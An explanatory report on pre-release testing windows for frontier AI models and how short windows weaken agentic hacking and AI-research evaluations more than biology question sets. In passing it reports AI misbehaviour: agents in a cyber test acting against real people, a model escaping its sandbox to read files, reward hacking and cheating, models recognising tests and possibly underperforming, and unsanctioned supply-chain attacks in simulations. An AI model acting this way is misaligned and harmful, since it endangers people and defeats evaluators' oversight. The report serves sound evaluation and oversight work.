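# Short testing windows before AI model releases and what they cost in cyber, AI research and biology

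## What testers do with a new model before its release

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, test each new model for dangerous abilities before they release it, and often let outside bodies test it too. The outside testers' window runs from their first access to the model until their findings are due, or until the release if there is no earlier deadline. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers still tend to get days rather than weeks.

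A short testing window may well weaken tests of hacking and AI research more than tests of biological knowledge. No published experiment seems to have varied only the length of the window, so the argument has to start from how testers spend their time.

### Who tests, and for what

Developers do much of the testing themselves. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 covers tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to what a model can do.

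External evaluators, meaning bodies outside the developer that test its model, include nonprofits, private firms and government institutes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer, including AI research. It is funded by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free model access that they supply. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations going back to those of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. SecureBio, another nonprofit, works on biological risks. Irregular is a private firm that tests hacking ability, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from three suites of tests that it ran with OpenAI. Among government bodies, the UK has its AI Security Institute (AISI), and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentions an American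 one with similar expertise, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Testers' access to an unreleased model depends largely on the developer's consent. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). The US government had asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until release. It has since dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a Telegraph story.

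The hazards are help with biological weapons, hacking, and automated AI research. In biology, the worry is mostly about advice. A model might greatly increase the number of people able to create an engineered pandemic "by giving advice or technical insights" (METR, 2024). In hacking, the worry is increasingly that models will do the hacking themselves. In AI research, the worry is that models will take over building their successors, and abilities will then grow faster than anyone can check them.

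This difference affects the choice of test. Testers can sample a model's advice by asking it questions, but to find out whether it can break into a network, they have to give it a network to attack. The type of hazard doesn't fully determine the test, though. Testers also ask models questions about hacking, and in biology they sometimes run uplift studies, trials that measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. These trials can take far longer than asking a model a set of questions.

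Developers use test results mainly to decide which safeguards a release needs. Several have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or hold a release back. In its *Safety overview* (2026), for example, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks, with no need for step-by-step human help. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections. Before the launch, it had said that only a group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions at first.

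More often a developer wants to show that a model falls short of a threshold. In June 2026, METR (2026) concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The main risk with such a finding is a false negative, where the model has the dangerous ability but the tests miss it. Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access, including more time, makes false negatives less likely because testers can then design tests for the particular model and rerun, adapt and debug them.

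### The testers' vocabulary

In a knowledge test, the model answers each of a set of questions in one reply, and the tester marks the replies against known answers. A restaurant could test a candidate for a cook's job in the same way, with a written quiz on food hygiene.

In an agentic test, testers give the model a task that it carries out over many steps, using tools in a computer environment. The model might read some files, write a program, run it, and try again if it crashes.

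A language model alone only produces text, so the tester surrounds it with a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to tools, returns the output and lets the model take many steps towards a goal. Elicitation means getting the model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, retries or further training.

Testers call a failure spurious when it comes from the test setup or a fixable habit of the model rather than a lack of ability. Such a failure doesn't show what the model is capable of. Some models, for example, finish the first step of a task and then wait for permission to continue. METR's (2024) guidelines on elicitation also list a bug that cuts off part of the instructions, refusals on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left.

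The token budget limits how much text a model can read and write in one attempt at a task, measured in tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). If the budget is too small, the model runs out of tokens before finishing a task it could have completed. METR's 2024 protocol recommended a budget worth at least twice the cost of human labour for the same task.

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Pass@k therefore suits hazards where an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success, not work that requires reliable results.

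An upper bound is a level that the evaluator is confident the model's ability does not exceed. Upper bounds are hard to establish because one success proves that the model can do a task, whereas a failure has many possible explanations, including bad luck. Ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26%. Thirty failures in a row bring that figure just under 10%. More attempts don't help if a fault in the test setup, such as a broken tool, caused every failure.

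### An agentic test, step by step

Testers start by connecting the model. For an unreleased model, METR's current routine begins with access controls and debugging an interface that may behave in new ways, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The materials developers provide vary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint (a version of a model saved at some point in its training), a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, and a setup guide for OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

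Hacking tests need extra preparation because testers ask a model to attack things. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. It was not ready to resume most testing until around the start of October. Anthropic reported a milder incident in which an outside partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it.

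Next the testers try the model on a development set, a small group of practice tasks that do not count towards the score. METR also picks a scaffold at this stage, which can affect the results. In January 2026 METR moved its tests from one software framework to another and compared five models on both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old framework, and METR (2026) took this as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. The estimated time horizon of o3 (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time) was 94 minutes under the old framework and 78 under the new one. That is not a large gap given METR's wide error margins, but both frameworks were mature by then. A scaffold that testers adapt to an unfamiliar model in two days could plausibly do worse.

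Then people read transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote, what it did and what the computer returned, because a score of zero looks the same whatever caused it. METR's guidelines separate spurious failures from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept. "Tradeoffs" fall between the two, and fixing one for one task may cause trouble on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. According to METR, an attentive person who can follow complex instructions should be able to catch a model's bad habits without expert knowledge, and the same mistake usually turns up several times.

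Testers then fix what they can, for example by changing the prompt, the tools or the scaffold, or by training the model a little further. Sometimes the task itself needs fixing. In January 2026, after using its tasks for most of a year, METR rewrote the definitions of 40 of the 170 and dropped 15 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

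Testers repeat a cycle of testing, reading and repair. Under METR's guidelines, they stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure on the development set and with either all the major types of failure or the five most important causes of failure.

Testers run the full set of tasks only after tuning the scaffold on separate ones, so that they don't tune it to the problems they will use to score the model. METR starts six independent runs of each task, about a thousand in all. These should finish in about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR has to restart runs. It repeats each task because the same model with the same instructions can pass once and fail the next time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed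 results on the rest.

After the full run, testers read through the runs again, checking the successes as closely as the failures. The 2024 guidelines call for a written explanation of every run that scored below the maximum. METR also looks for reward hacks, where a model exploits a bug or breaks the rules of the task to get a high score. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how such runs were counted.

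The last step is to rerun. Where a failure was spurious, the testers can fix the fault and repeat the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count it as a success. Statistics can force a repeat as well. Suppose the evaluator wants 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold, and the margin of error still includes the threshold. METR's protocol then calls for another pass through all the tasks, and another, until the margin clears the threshold or the evaluator decides to treat the model as above it. (The US and UK institutes used a five-step procedure along similar lines on OpenAI's o1.)

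### The same steps for a question set

A question set needs the same connection to the model, and a new interface can cause trouble here too. After that, the development stage only involves trying a small batch of questions to see whether the model refuses and whether the marking program can read its answers. In the simplest case, the model answers each question in a single step, so testers don't have to choose tools or deal with an environment that crashes halfway through or a model that loses its way during a long task.

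In question-and-answer tests, testers can skip most of the work of reading the model's replies. A wrong letter on a multiple-choice question usually reflects a wrong answer rather than a fault in the test, and a program can pick out refusals and unreadable replies. Free-text answers take more effort because a person or another model has to judge them. Fixing a test mostly means rewording the prompt, and rerunning it takes minutes.

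Refusals are the main obstacle that a longer testing window does not reduce. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous biology questions, so a tester who has only the ordinary version may measure the safeguards rather than the model's knowledge. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators get a better idea of the upper bound of a model's abilities from a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse. The developer decides whether testers get one.

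Interpreting the results also takes as long as before. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that covers what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result informed decisions. A program can produce a score of 80% in half an hour, but people have to work out what that score means for the risk of an attack. Writing good questions is slow too, though testers do that before the window opens. They also build agentic tasks in advance, but a new model tends to expose faults in those tasks that no earlier model ran into.

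### METR's one-month yardstick

In March 2024, METR published version 0.1 of its *Resources*, a collection of tasks, tools and guidelines. METR called its recommended level of elicitation "hopefully achievable by a small team within a month", assuming the team already had its setup in place and had experience with this kind of test. In the collection's protocol, METR similarly aimed for a small team to be able to complete the whole evaluation in around a month for a few million dollars.

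These were hopes, since METR had not yet done a full evaluation by this method, and it described its recommendations on elicitation as informed guesses. It warned that the work was labour-intensive and that the score could come out too low if a fixable weakness never showed up as a specific failure, or too high if testers dismissed a real failure as spurious.

METR does not seem to have withdrawn or explicitly revised its 2024 figure of a month. The nearest thing to an update is its current statement that a time-horizon measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, and that it is working to make the process faster. The two figures are not directly comparable, so this is not a cut from four weeks to two. The month was a target for a procedure that included at least basic further training of the model, while one to two weeks is the minimum for a practised team with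 a standing set of tasks and a routine for running them. The 2024 figure is best read as a record of what METR thought thorough work would need before it had tried the whole procedure.

### A worked time budget

In this hypothetical example, a team wants a model to attempt 300 questions and 40 agentic tasks ten times each, and it can run 100 attempts at once. Each attempt takes one minute for a question and eight hours for an agentic task. The running time is the number of attempts times the length of an attempt, divided by 100. Five people working eight-hour days read all the agentic transcripts, spending 15 minutes on each.

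| | Question set | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 300 × 10 = 3,000 | 40 × 10 = 400 |
| Running time, one round | 30 minutes | 32 hours |
| Reading, one round | a quick look at refusals | 100 person-hours, or 2.5 days for five people |
| Running time, three rounds | 1.5 hours | 96 hours, or 4 days |
| Reading, three rounds | a quick look each time | 7.5 working days |

The rounds have to run one after another, so the agentic tasks take about eleven and a half days in total, even if the team works through weekends. A sensible team would shorten this by using a small development set for the early rounds, as METR does. But the estimate leaves out the time needed to connect the model, deal with crashed runs, make the repairs and write up the findings.

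More computing power would reduce the 32 hours. If all 400 attempts could run at once, a round would take eight hours. Adding more capacity would not shorten it further, because each step in an attempt has to wait for the one before. (A task that takes an agent eight hours would take a person much longer. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.) Faster hardware would shorten each attempt, but an outside tester who reaches the model through the developer's servers has little control over that. METR's guidelines list queues and rate limits (caps on how many requests a server accepts) among the things that can spoil a run.

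Twenty readers would finish a round in five hours instead of 2.5 days, if they knew the tasks well enough to tell whether a broken tool or the model caused a failure.

Using AI to read transcripts would reduce the 100 person-hours. METR already does some of this, and its *Progress Report* (2025) reports that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. METR still has several people check the runs that the software or its own staff flag. If an AI reader passed one transcript in five to a person, people would have 80 left to read, which would take 20 person-hours, or half a day for the team of five. But the AI reader might mistake a spurious failure for a real one. No person would then look at it, and the failure would count in the score as a lack of ability.

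With room for 400 attempts at once and an AI reader of this kind, a round takes eight hours to run and four to read. Three rounds take 36 hours if the readers are available as soon as the runs finish. More spending could therefore remove most of the eleven and a half days. The rounds would still have to happen one after another, because each later round tests repairs to problems found by reading the earlier one. A round also can't be shorter than its longest single run, and that minimum will probably rise. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks and has been working to add longer ones. If a single attempt took three days, three rounds would take nine days, even with unlimited computing power and instant reading.

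## How many days outside testers have had

Three rounds of agentic testing took about eleven and a half days in the hypothetical budget above. Most testing windows that developers and evaluators have disclosed are shorter. Since autumn 2024, the shortest disclosed window has been three working days, for the UK's AISI, and the longest about three weeks, for METR.

The fullest list of testing windows is in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes evaluators' reports and system cards (the reports developers publish on a new model's testing) up to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it and asks readers to check the originals. At least one attribution looks wrong, because the list credits "Stein et al." with a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appears word for word in the first footnote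 of Charnock and colleagues. The figure is the same either way, but the rows marked "via miclchen" below are second-hand and could contain other errors.

First-hand reports are available for two later models. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release (METR, 2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR listed the access it received but not how long it lasted, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests by SecureBio, Irregular and AISI without giving their lengths.

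| Model (release) | Evaluator | Subject of the test | Window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | METR | autonomy, AI research | 28 August to 9 September, 12 days | METR's report, via miclchen |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | autonomy, AI research | 3 to 9 September, 6 days | METR's report, via miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | autonomy, AI research | about a week for most of the work | METR's report, via miclchen |
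| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | autonomy, AI research | 7 days | System card, via miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | autonomy, AI research | 15 days, or three weeks | System card and METR's report, via miclchen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | autonomy, AI research | 10 July to 1 August, about three weeks | METR's report, via miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI, Apollo Research | deception (Apollo) | less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
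| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | autonomy, AI research | 10 days to first findings, two weeks in all | METR's report, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | – | 8 days from 13 November | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | US CAISI | – | one week | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | – | 3 working days | System card, via miclchen |
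| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | US CAISI | – | one week | System card, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | biology | 2 to 9 April, 8 days | System card, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | METR, SecureBio, Irregular, AISI | AI research, biology, hacking | not stated | METR; OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | AI research | 10 business days | METR |

A dash means that the list does not give the subject of the test. CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.

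METR had eight of the windows with a known length, and SecureBio had the only one in biology. No window with a known length is labelled as a hacking test. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card covers hacking tests by Irregular and both government institutes, but miclchen lists a length only for SecureBio's work. The table therefore can't show whether hacking testers get more or less time than biology testers. Evidence that a short window hinders hacking testers more would have to come from what each kind of tester can do in the same number of days.

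### Three Claude releases

Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025 and launched the model the following Monday. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them, also had access. In the system card, as miclchen quotes it, Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround". This timeline is consistent with testers having "less than a week" to evaluate the model, because they have to hand over their findings before launch if the developer is to use them.

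Claude Opus 4.5 followed eight weeks later, on 24 November. AISI tested it for eight days from 13 November, which left Anthropic a few days to read the results. CAISI had a week and spent at least two to three days of it red-teaming, which means attacking the model or trying to make it misbehave. It may have spent the rest setting up, waiting for runs or writing.

AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched on 5 February 2026, and CAISI again had a week. Even one round of the agentic tests in the hypothetical budget would not have fitted into AISI's window. AISI may have had more readers or used shorter tasks than that budget assumes, but it would still have had very little time for repairs and reruns. What it would have found with three weeks is unknown.

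### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch, and a second on Monday 26 January, ten days before. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for actual testing. According to the system card, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time", so it decided not to give a formal assessment "at this stage".

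The difficulty was probably that testers can only find out whether a model deceives people by seeing how it behaves when it takes the situation for real. Anthropic wrote in the card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model can often tell tests from real use, even when it doesn't say so. If such a model behaves well in a test, that may be only because it has recognised the test. Apollo would then learn little from ready-made scenarios and would have to build new ones.

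This problem affects tests of ability less. A hacking test still measures what a model can do even if the model detects the test, unless it deliberately underperforms. Capability testers also write most of their tasks before the window opens. Apollo's decision is therefore only weak evidence that short windows spoil tests of hacking or AI research, and it isn't evidence about biology.

When a new model defeated the tests Apollo had ready, Apollo judged that it could not build replacements in the days it had. Capability testers can end up in the same position, as METR did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR's usual measurement became unreliable. The card doesn't specify how long Apollo's experiments would have taken, so a month might also have been too short.

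Apollo still tests new models for developers. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an alignment evaluation by Apollo.

### The Financial Times account

The best-known claim that testing windows have shrunk appeared in the Financial Times on 11 April 2025. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and groups "just days" to evaluate its models, and that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, compares this with six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

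According to City AM's one-line summary, OpenAI replied that it was still prioritising safety, through automated tools and tests of "near final" models. Automation makes up for short testing windows better with question sets than with agentic tests. Testing a near-final model also leaves some doubt about whatever the developer changes afterwards.

The six-month figure for GPT-4 is plausible. According to miclchen, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the March 2023 release, although the system card does not state how long any of them had the model. But their job was to probe the model "qualitatively" and give feedback on it. METR spent most of its later testing windows running agentic tasks, so comparing six months with a week partly means comparing two kinds of work.

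METR's testing windows fit the newspaper's account for some models but not others. METR had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5 and about three weeks with o3. It dates its o3 report to 16 April 2025, five days after the story. Other testers may have had much less time with o3. Neither summary names a tester who had "just days", so nobody can check the claim against a particular window.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

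OpenAI reported in its system card that METR's work on o3 lasted 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. Both are right if OpenAI counted working days, but the quoted passages don't specify calendar or working days. The difference matters in windows this short. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 ran from a Thursday to the next Thursday and included six weekdays, while METR's ten business days with Opus 5.5 covered two full weeks.

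It is also often unclear when a window ended, because evaluators tend to publish the date they delivered their findings, and the deadline may have been later. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release on 7 August, but shared preliminary results on 1 August. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ten days passed between the first checkpoint and the preliminary findings, but METR wrote that its evaluation took two weeks, presumably because it kept working after reporting.

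Even the release date can be ambiguous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model would go to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to paying users over the following days. The GPT-5.6 system card is dated 9 July 2026, but it contains an update note from 27 June, and METR published its report on 26 June, so an earlier version of the card was apparently in circulation about two weeks earlier.

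Testers often work on a different version from the one the public gets. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. A developer can lengthen a window by handing the model over earlier in training, but the testers then know less about the version that is released. If a new checkpoint arrives partway through, they may also have to repeat some of their runs.

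A tester with access to a model can't always test it at full speed. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that researchers often share a single connection with other testers, which limits how many requests they can send. They quickly reach the cap and can't run large evaluations in the days they have. In the hypothetical budget, halving the number of attempts that can run at once would lengthen a 32-hour round to 64 hours. Testers could easily get less done in two weeks under a tight cap than in one week without it.

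### Releases with no published window

Many models went through outside tests whose length nobody has published, as miclchen points out. Contracts may be part of the reason. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. The terms of these agreements are confidential, and testers need OpenAI's written approval to publish research from the work. OpenAI has evidently let METR publish the length of several windows, so the contracts don't always prevent disclosure. In the same post, OpenAI said testers can receive early checkpoints and models with fewer safeguards, among other things, but it promised no minimum amount of time.

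It is hard to say which way the missing windows bias the table. An evaluator with little time has a reason to mention it, because readers will then make allowances for thin results. METR's remark that it did its o3 work in "only three weeks" seems to be such a caveat. A developer that gave evaluators little time has a reason not to mention it.

The gap is widest for the strongest recent models. As of late November 2026, METR listed no evaluation report on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. It may still have tested some of them, since its list also has no report on Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's system card for those two models cites outside testing by METR.

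It is easier to find out who tested GPT-6 Astra than how long they had. AISI tested it for unauthorised attacks before its public release, as it reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), and Irregular ran its hacking suites with OpenAI. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on 1 December, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's system card. The paper's abstract doesn't date the tests, so the gap doesn't show how long the testing window was, or even whether the work began after release.

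### Whether windows are getting shorter

METR's testing windows grew during 2025 and then shrank somewhat. It had about a week for most of its early tests, three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 5.5. METR regarded GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an incremental improvement on models it already knew, which explains the shorter window. It gave no such reason for Opus 5.5 and called that evaluation "preliminary". In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found outside access inconsistent overall but counted longer time frames among the recent improvements.

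AISI's testing windows with Anthropic, by contrast, were steady at first and then shrank. AISI had under a week for Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5, three working days for Opus 4.6 and no time at all for Claude Mythos 5.1. But these are only four releases by one developer, and the refusal over Mythos 5.1 may have been due more to the US government's request to keep new models from AISI than to a hurried schedule.

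Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The Financial Times' sources had said much the same a year earlier. Neither account includes dates to compare with the table.

The decline looks steeper when earlier releases are included. Outside red-teamers worked on successive snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch on 13 May, and Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro. miclchen inferred the GPT-4o figure from the dates of the whole programme, so an individual tester may have had the model for much less time. Since autumn 2024, the disclosed windows have moved up and down between three working days and about three weeks. These figures are too irregular, and depend too much on METR, to establish a trend.

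Some evaluators want to separate testing from releases. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. METR has begun to assess whole companies as well as single models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had a high level of access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Such assessments don't have to fit into the days before a launch, so they don't belong in a table of pre-release windows.

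As models handle longer tasks, tests that must be finished within the testing window are becoming harder to complete in the same number of days. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours and 42 minutes. Seven months later, even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as long, though METR didn't consider that figure robust.

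## The joint US and UK test of OpenAI's o1 in three domains

A fair comparison of domains would require testing one model in hacking, AI research and biology during the same window. The closest published case is from late 2024, when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested a single early version of OpenAI's o1 in all three domains, during one limited period of access before o1's release on 5 December. (These government institutes are now called CAISI and AISI, respectively.) The institutes didn't publish the length of that period, so o1 is missing from the table of windows above. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the institutes' tests but leaves out the results.

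The scores are long out of date. o1 failed most of the UK institute's "apprentice"-level hacking tasks. Sixteen months later, GPT-5.5 solved all of the institute's lower-difficulty hacking tasks, according to OpenAI. The test is still useful because it shows how much each team did in the time it had and what the team left undone.

The institutes worked separately and compared their findings. Both published results on hacking and AI development, but only the US institute published results on biology. The US institute had help from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on hacking, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security on biology, according to the summary page, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

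### A model that had trouble with its tools

US AISI and UK AISI followed a five-step version of the usual cycle of testing, reading and repair. They tried the tests on a development set, fixed the faults they found and ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they worked on those with the development set, then ran the full set again and wrote the report.

The same institutes had recently tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October 2024. That test took only four steps (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes ran the full set of tasks once and corrected a few bugs in them while reviewing the results. The o1 test needed extra repairs and a second full run, which left less time for other work unless OpenAI gave the institutes extra days.

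The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. An agent's scaffold has to turn each reply into a command, so a reply in the wrong format leaves nothing to run and wastes a step. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might still score higher on many of the tests.

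Results on a set of tasks called Bugged Tools show how large the effect may have been. The UK institute gave o1 a thousand tasks that would each take a person about ten minutes. The model has to use external tools, notice when one has been deliberately broken, and respond correctly. On a single attempt, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, while its predecessor, o1-preview, succeeded 73%. With ten attempts at each task, o1 solved 64% and o1-preview solved 97%.

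Weaker reasoning is an unlikely explanation for the low score on Bugged Tools, because o1 beat o1-preview on several other sets in the same collection. For example, o1 scored 73% on finding information in stored documents, while o1-preview scored 54%. US AISI and UK AISI don't explain the low score, but the most likely cause is the fault in calling tools. If so, much of the 76% failure rate was spurious, and the repairs didn't remove those failures.

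The Bugged Tools result also pulls down o1's overall average. Across the UK institute's 14 families of tasks that take a person less than an hour, o1 averaged 55% on a single attempt and o1-preview averaged 60%. If o1 had matched o1-preview on Bugged Tools alone, its average would have been about 59%. A reader who saw only the averages could easily conclude that o1 was a slightly worse agent than o1-preview.

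### Hacking

The US institute tested o1 on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public capture-the-flag contests, in which contestants break into a system to find hidden text. o1 had ten attempts at each challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt, each containing one command. It succeeded on 34.5% of attempts (pass@1) and solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts (pass@10). The best results among the four comparison models were about 30% and 35%, respectively.

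o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three more in cryptography. It solved one of those three in only one of its ten attempts, so a team that ran each challenge once would probably have missed it. The UK institute had the opposite experience with an easy challenge called "my first pwnie". o1 failed it ten times, while two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved it once in ten. Ten failures in a row are common even for a model with that success rate, so o1's failure there means little.

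The limit of 100 messages probably held o1 back as well. It was no faster than the most efficient comparison model on challenges that take few messages, but US AISI and UK AISI found that it kept solving more challenges after the other models had levelled off. In the earlier test, the two institutes had found that halving the limit to 50 messages lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate by less than 1%. The 100-message limit was apparently too low for o1 even though it had been more than enough for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and testers could only find this out by running o1.

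o1 seems to have been an early case of something that became common. According to AISI, extra budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests until recently, because many models soon got stuck. In 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the limits on computing power changes both the measured ability of agents and how fast that ability appears to grow. Higher limits cost money, and they also make each attempt longer, which is a problem when the window is short.

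The UK institute ran 47 challenges of its own, 32 of them private. On tasks suited to a technical person with no security training, o1 had a pass@10 of 79%, compared with 90% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The report gives conflicting figures for tasks at apprentice level (one to three years of professional experience). Its summary of the hacking results gives both o1 and Claude a pass@10 of 46%, but the detailed results give 36% for o1 and 46% for Claude. The summary page, which the US institute updated in February 2025, also gives 36% for o1, so that is probably the intended figure. However, the report lists 13 tasks at this level, and five out of 13 would be 38%. The discrepancy seems to come from a single task, which determines whether o1 matched Claude or did worse.

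Only the UK hacking team attributed a gap in its findings partly to a lack of time. It said that time constraints and other limits of the exercise meant it was "not able to provide an assessment of the ceiling of capabilities for o1", and that more elicitation and manual probing would have given more insight. It had used only one agent design and had not adapted it to particular tasks.

In the earlier test, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed a task, the UK team probed manually, giving it hints or stepping in during the attempt to find out how much help it needed. On one network task, Claude found all the devices and formed a correct plan but could not carry it out. The UK team's account of its hacking tests on o1 describes no such probing. Together with the team's remark about time, this suggests that manual probing was among the things the team gave up, although the report doesn't say so directly.

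Some limits on the hacking tests would have remained even with more time. The UK institute had only two expert-level tasks, none at the level of a state-backed attacker, and no automated test of social engineering (tricking people into giving access). These gaps existed before OpenAI granted access, and testers can fill them between releases.

The American specialists also read transcripts of the hacking runs and commented on how realistic the challenges were. They may not have had to finish before the release, since the institutes published their report almost two weeks after it. But if they read any transcripts after the release, repairs and new runs would have come too late to inform the release decision.

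### AI development

For AI development, the US institute used MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to make a machine-learning model more accurate or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement on a simple starting point, and 100% means matching the best human result. An attempt ended when the agent finished, or after 100 messages or two hours of running tools.

o1 scored about 48% on an average attempt and about 81% when the institute counted only the best of ten attempts at each task. The 81% is closer to what a patient user could get, because in this kind of work it is easy to try several solutions and keep the best. A team with time for only one attempt per task would have seen something like the 48%. (The report describes nine tasks but lists results for eight, and the 48% matches the average of those eight.)

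The institute made the tasks easier to run in a short time. It dropped four of the original 13 because they had little or no starter code and the agent would have spent a long time setting up. It also wrote fuller instructions and added scripts that let the agent check the format of its answer. These changes are sensible, but setting up an experiment from scratch is part of AI research, and the remaining tasks barely test that skill.

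The institutes had run many of the same tests on the same older models only weeks before, so the two reports also show how much the test setup can affect a score. On MLAgentBench, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 57% in US AISI and UK AISI's earlier report to 49% in the o1 report, and the June 2024 version fell from 46% to 30%. Between the two reports, the institute had changed the limits on each attempt, the rules for submitting an answer and the number of attempts, and one task was missing from the later results. Chance may also explain some of the drop. The margins of error in the o1 report don't cover the choice of agent design, as US AISI and UK AISI point out, so a score can look more precise than it is.

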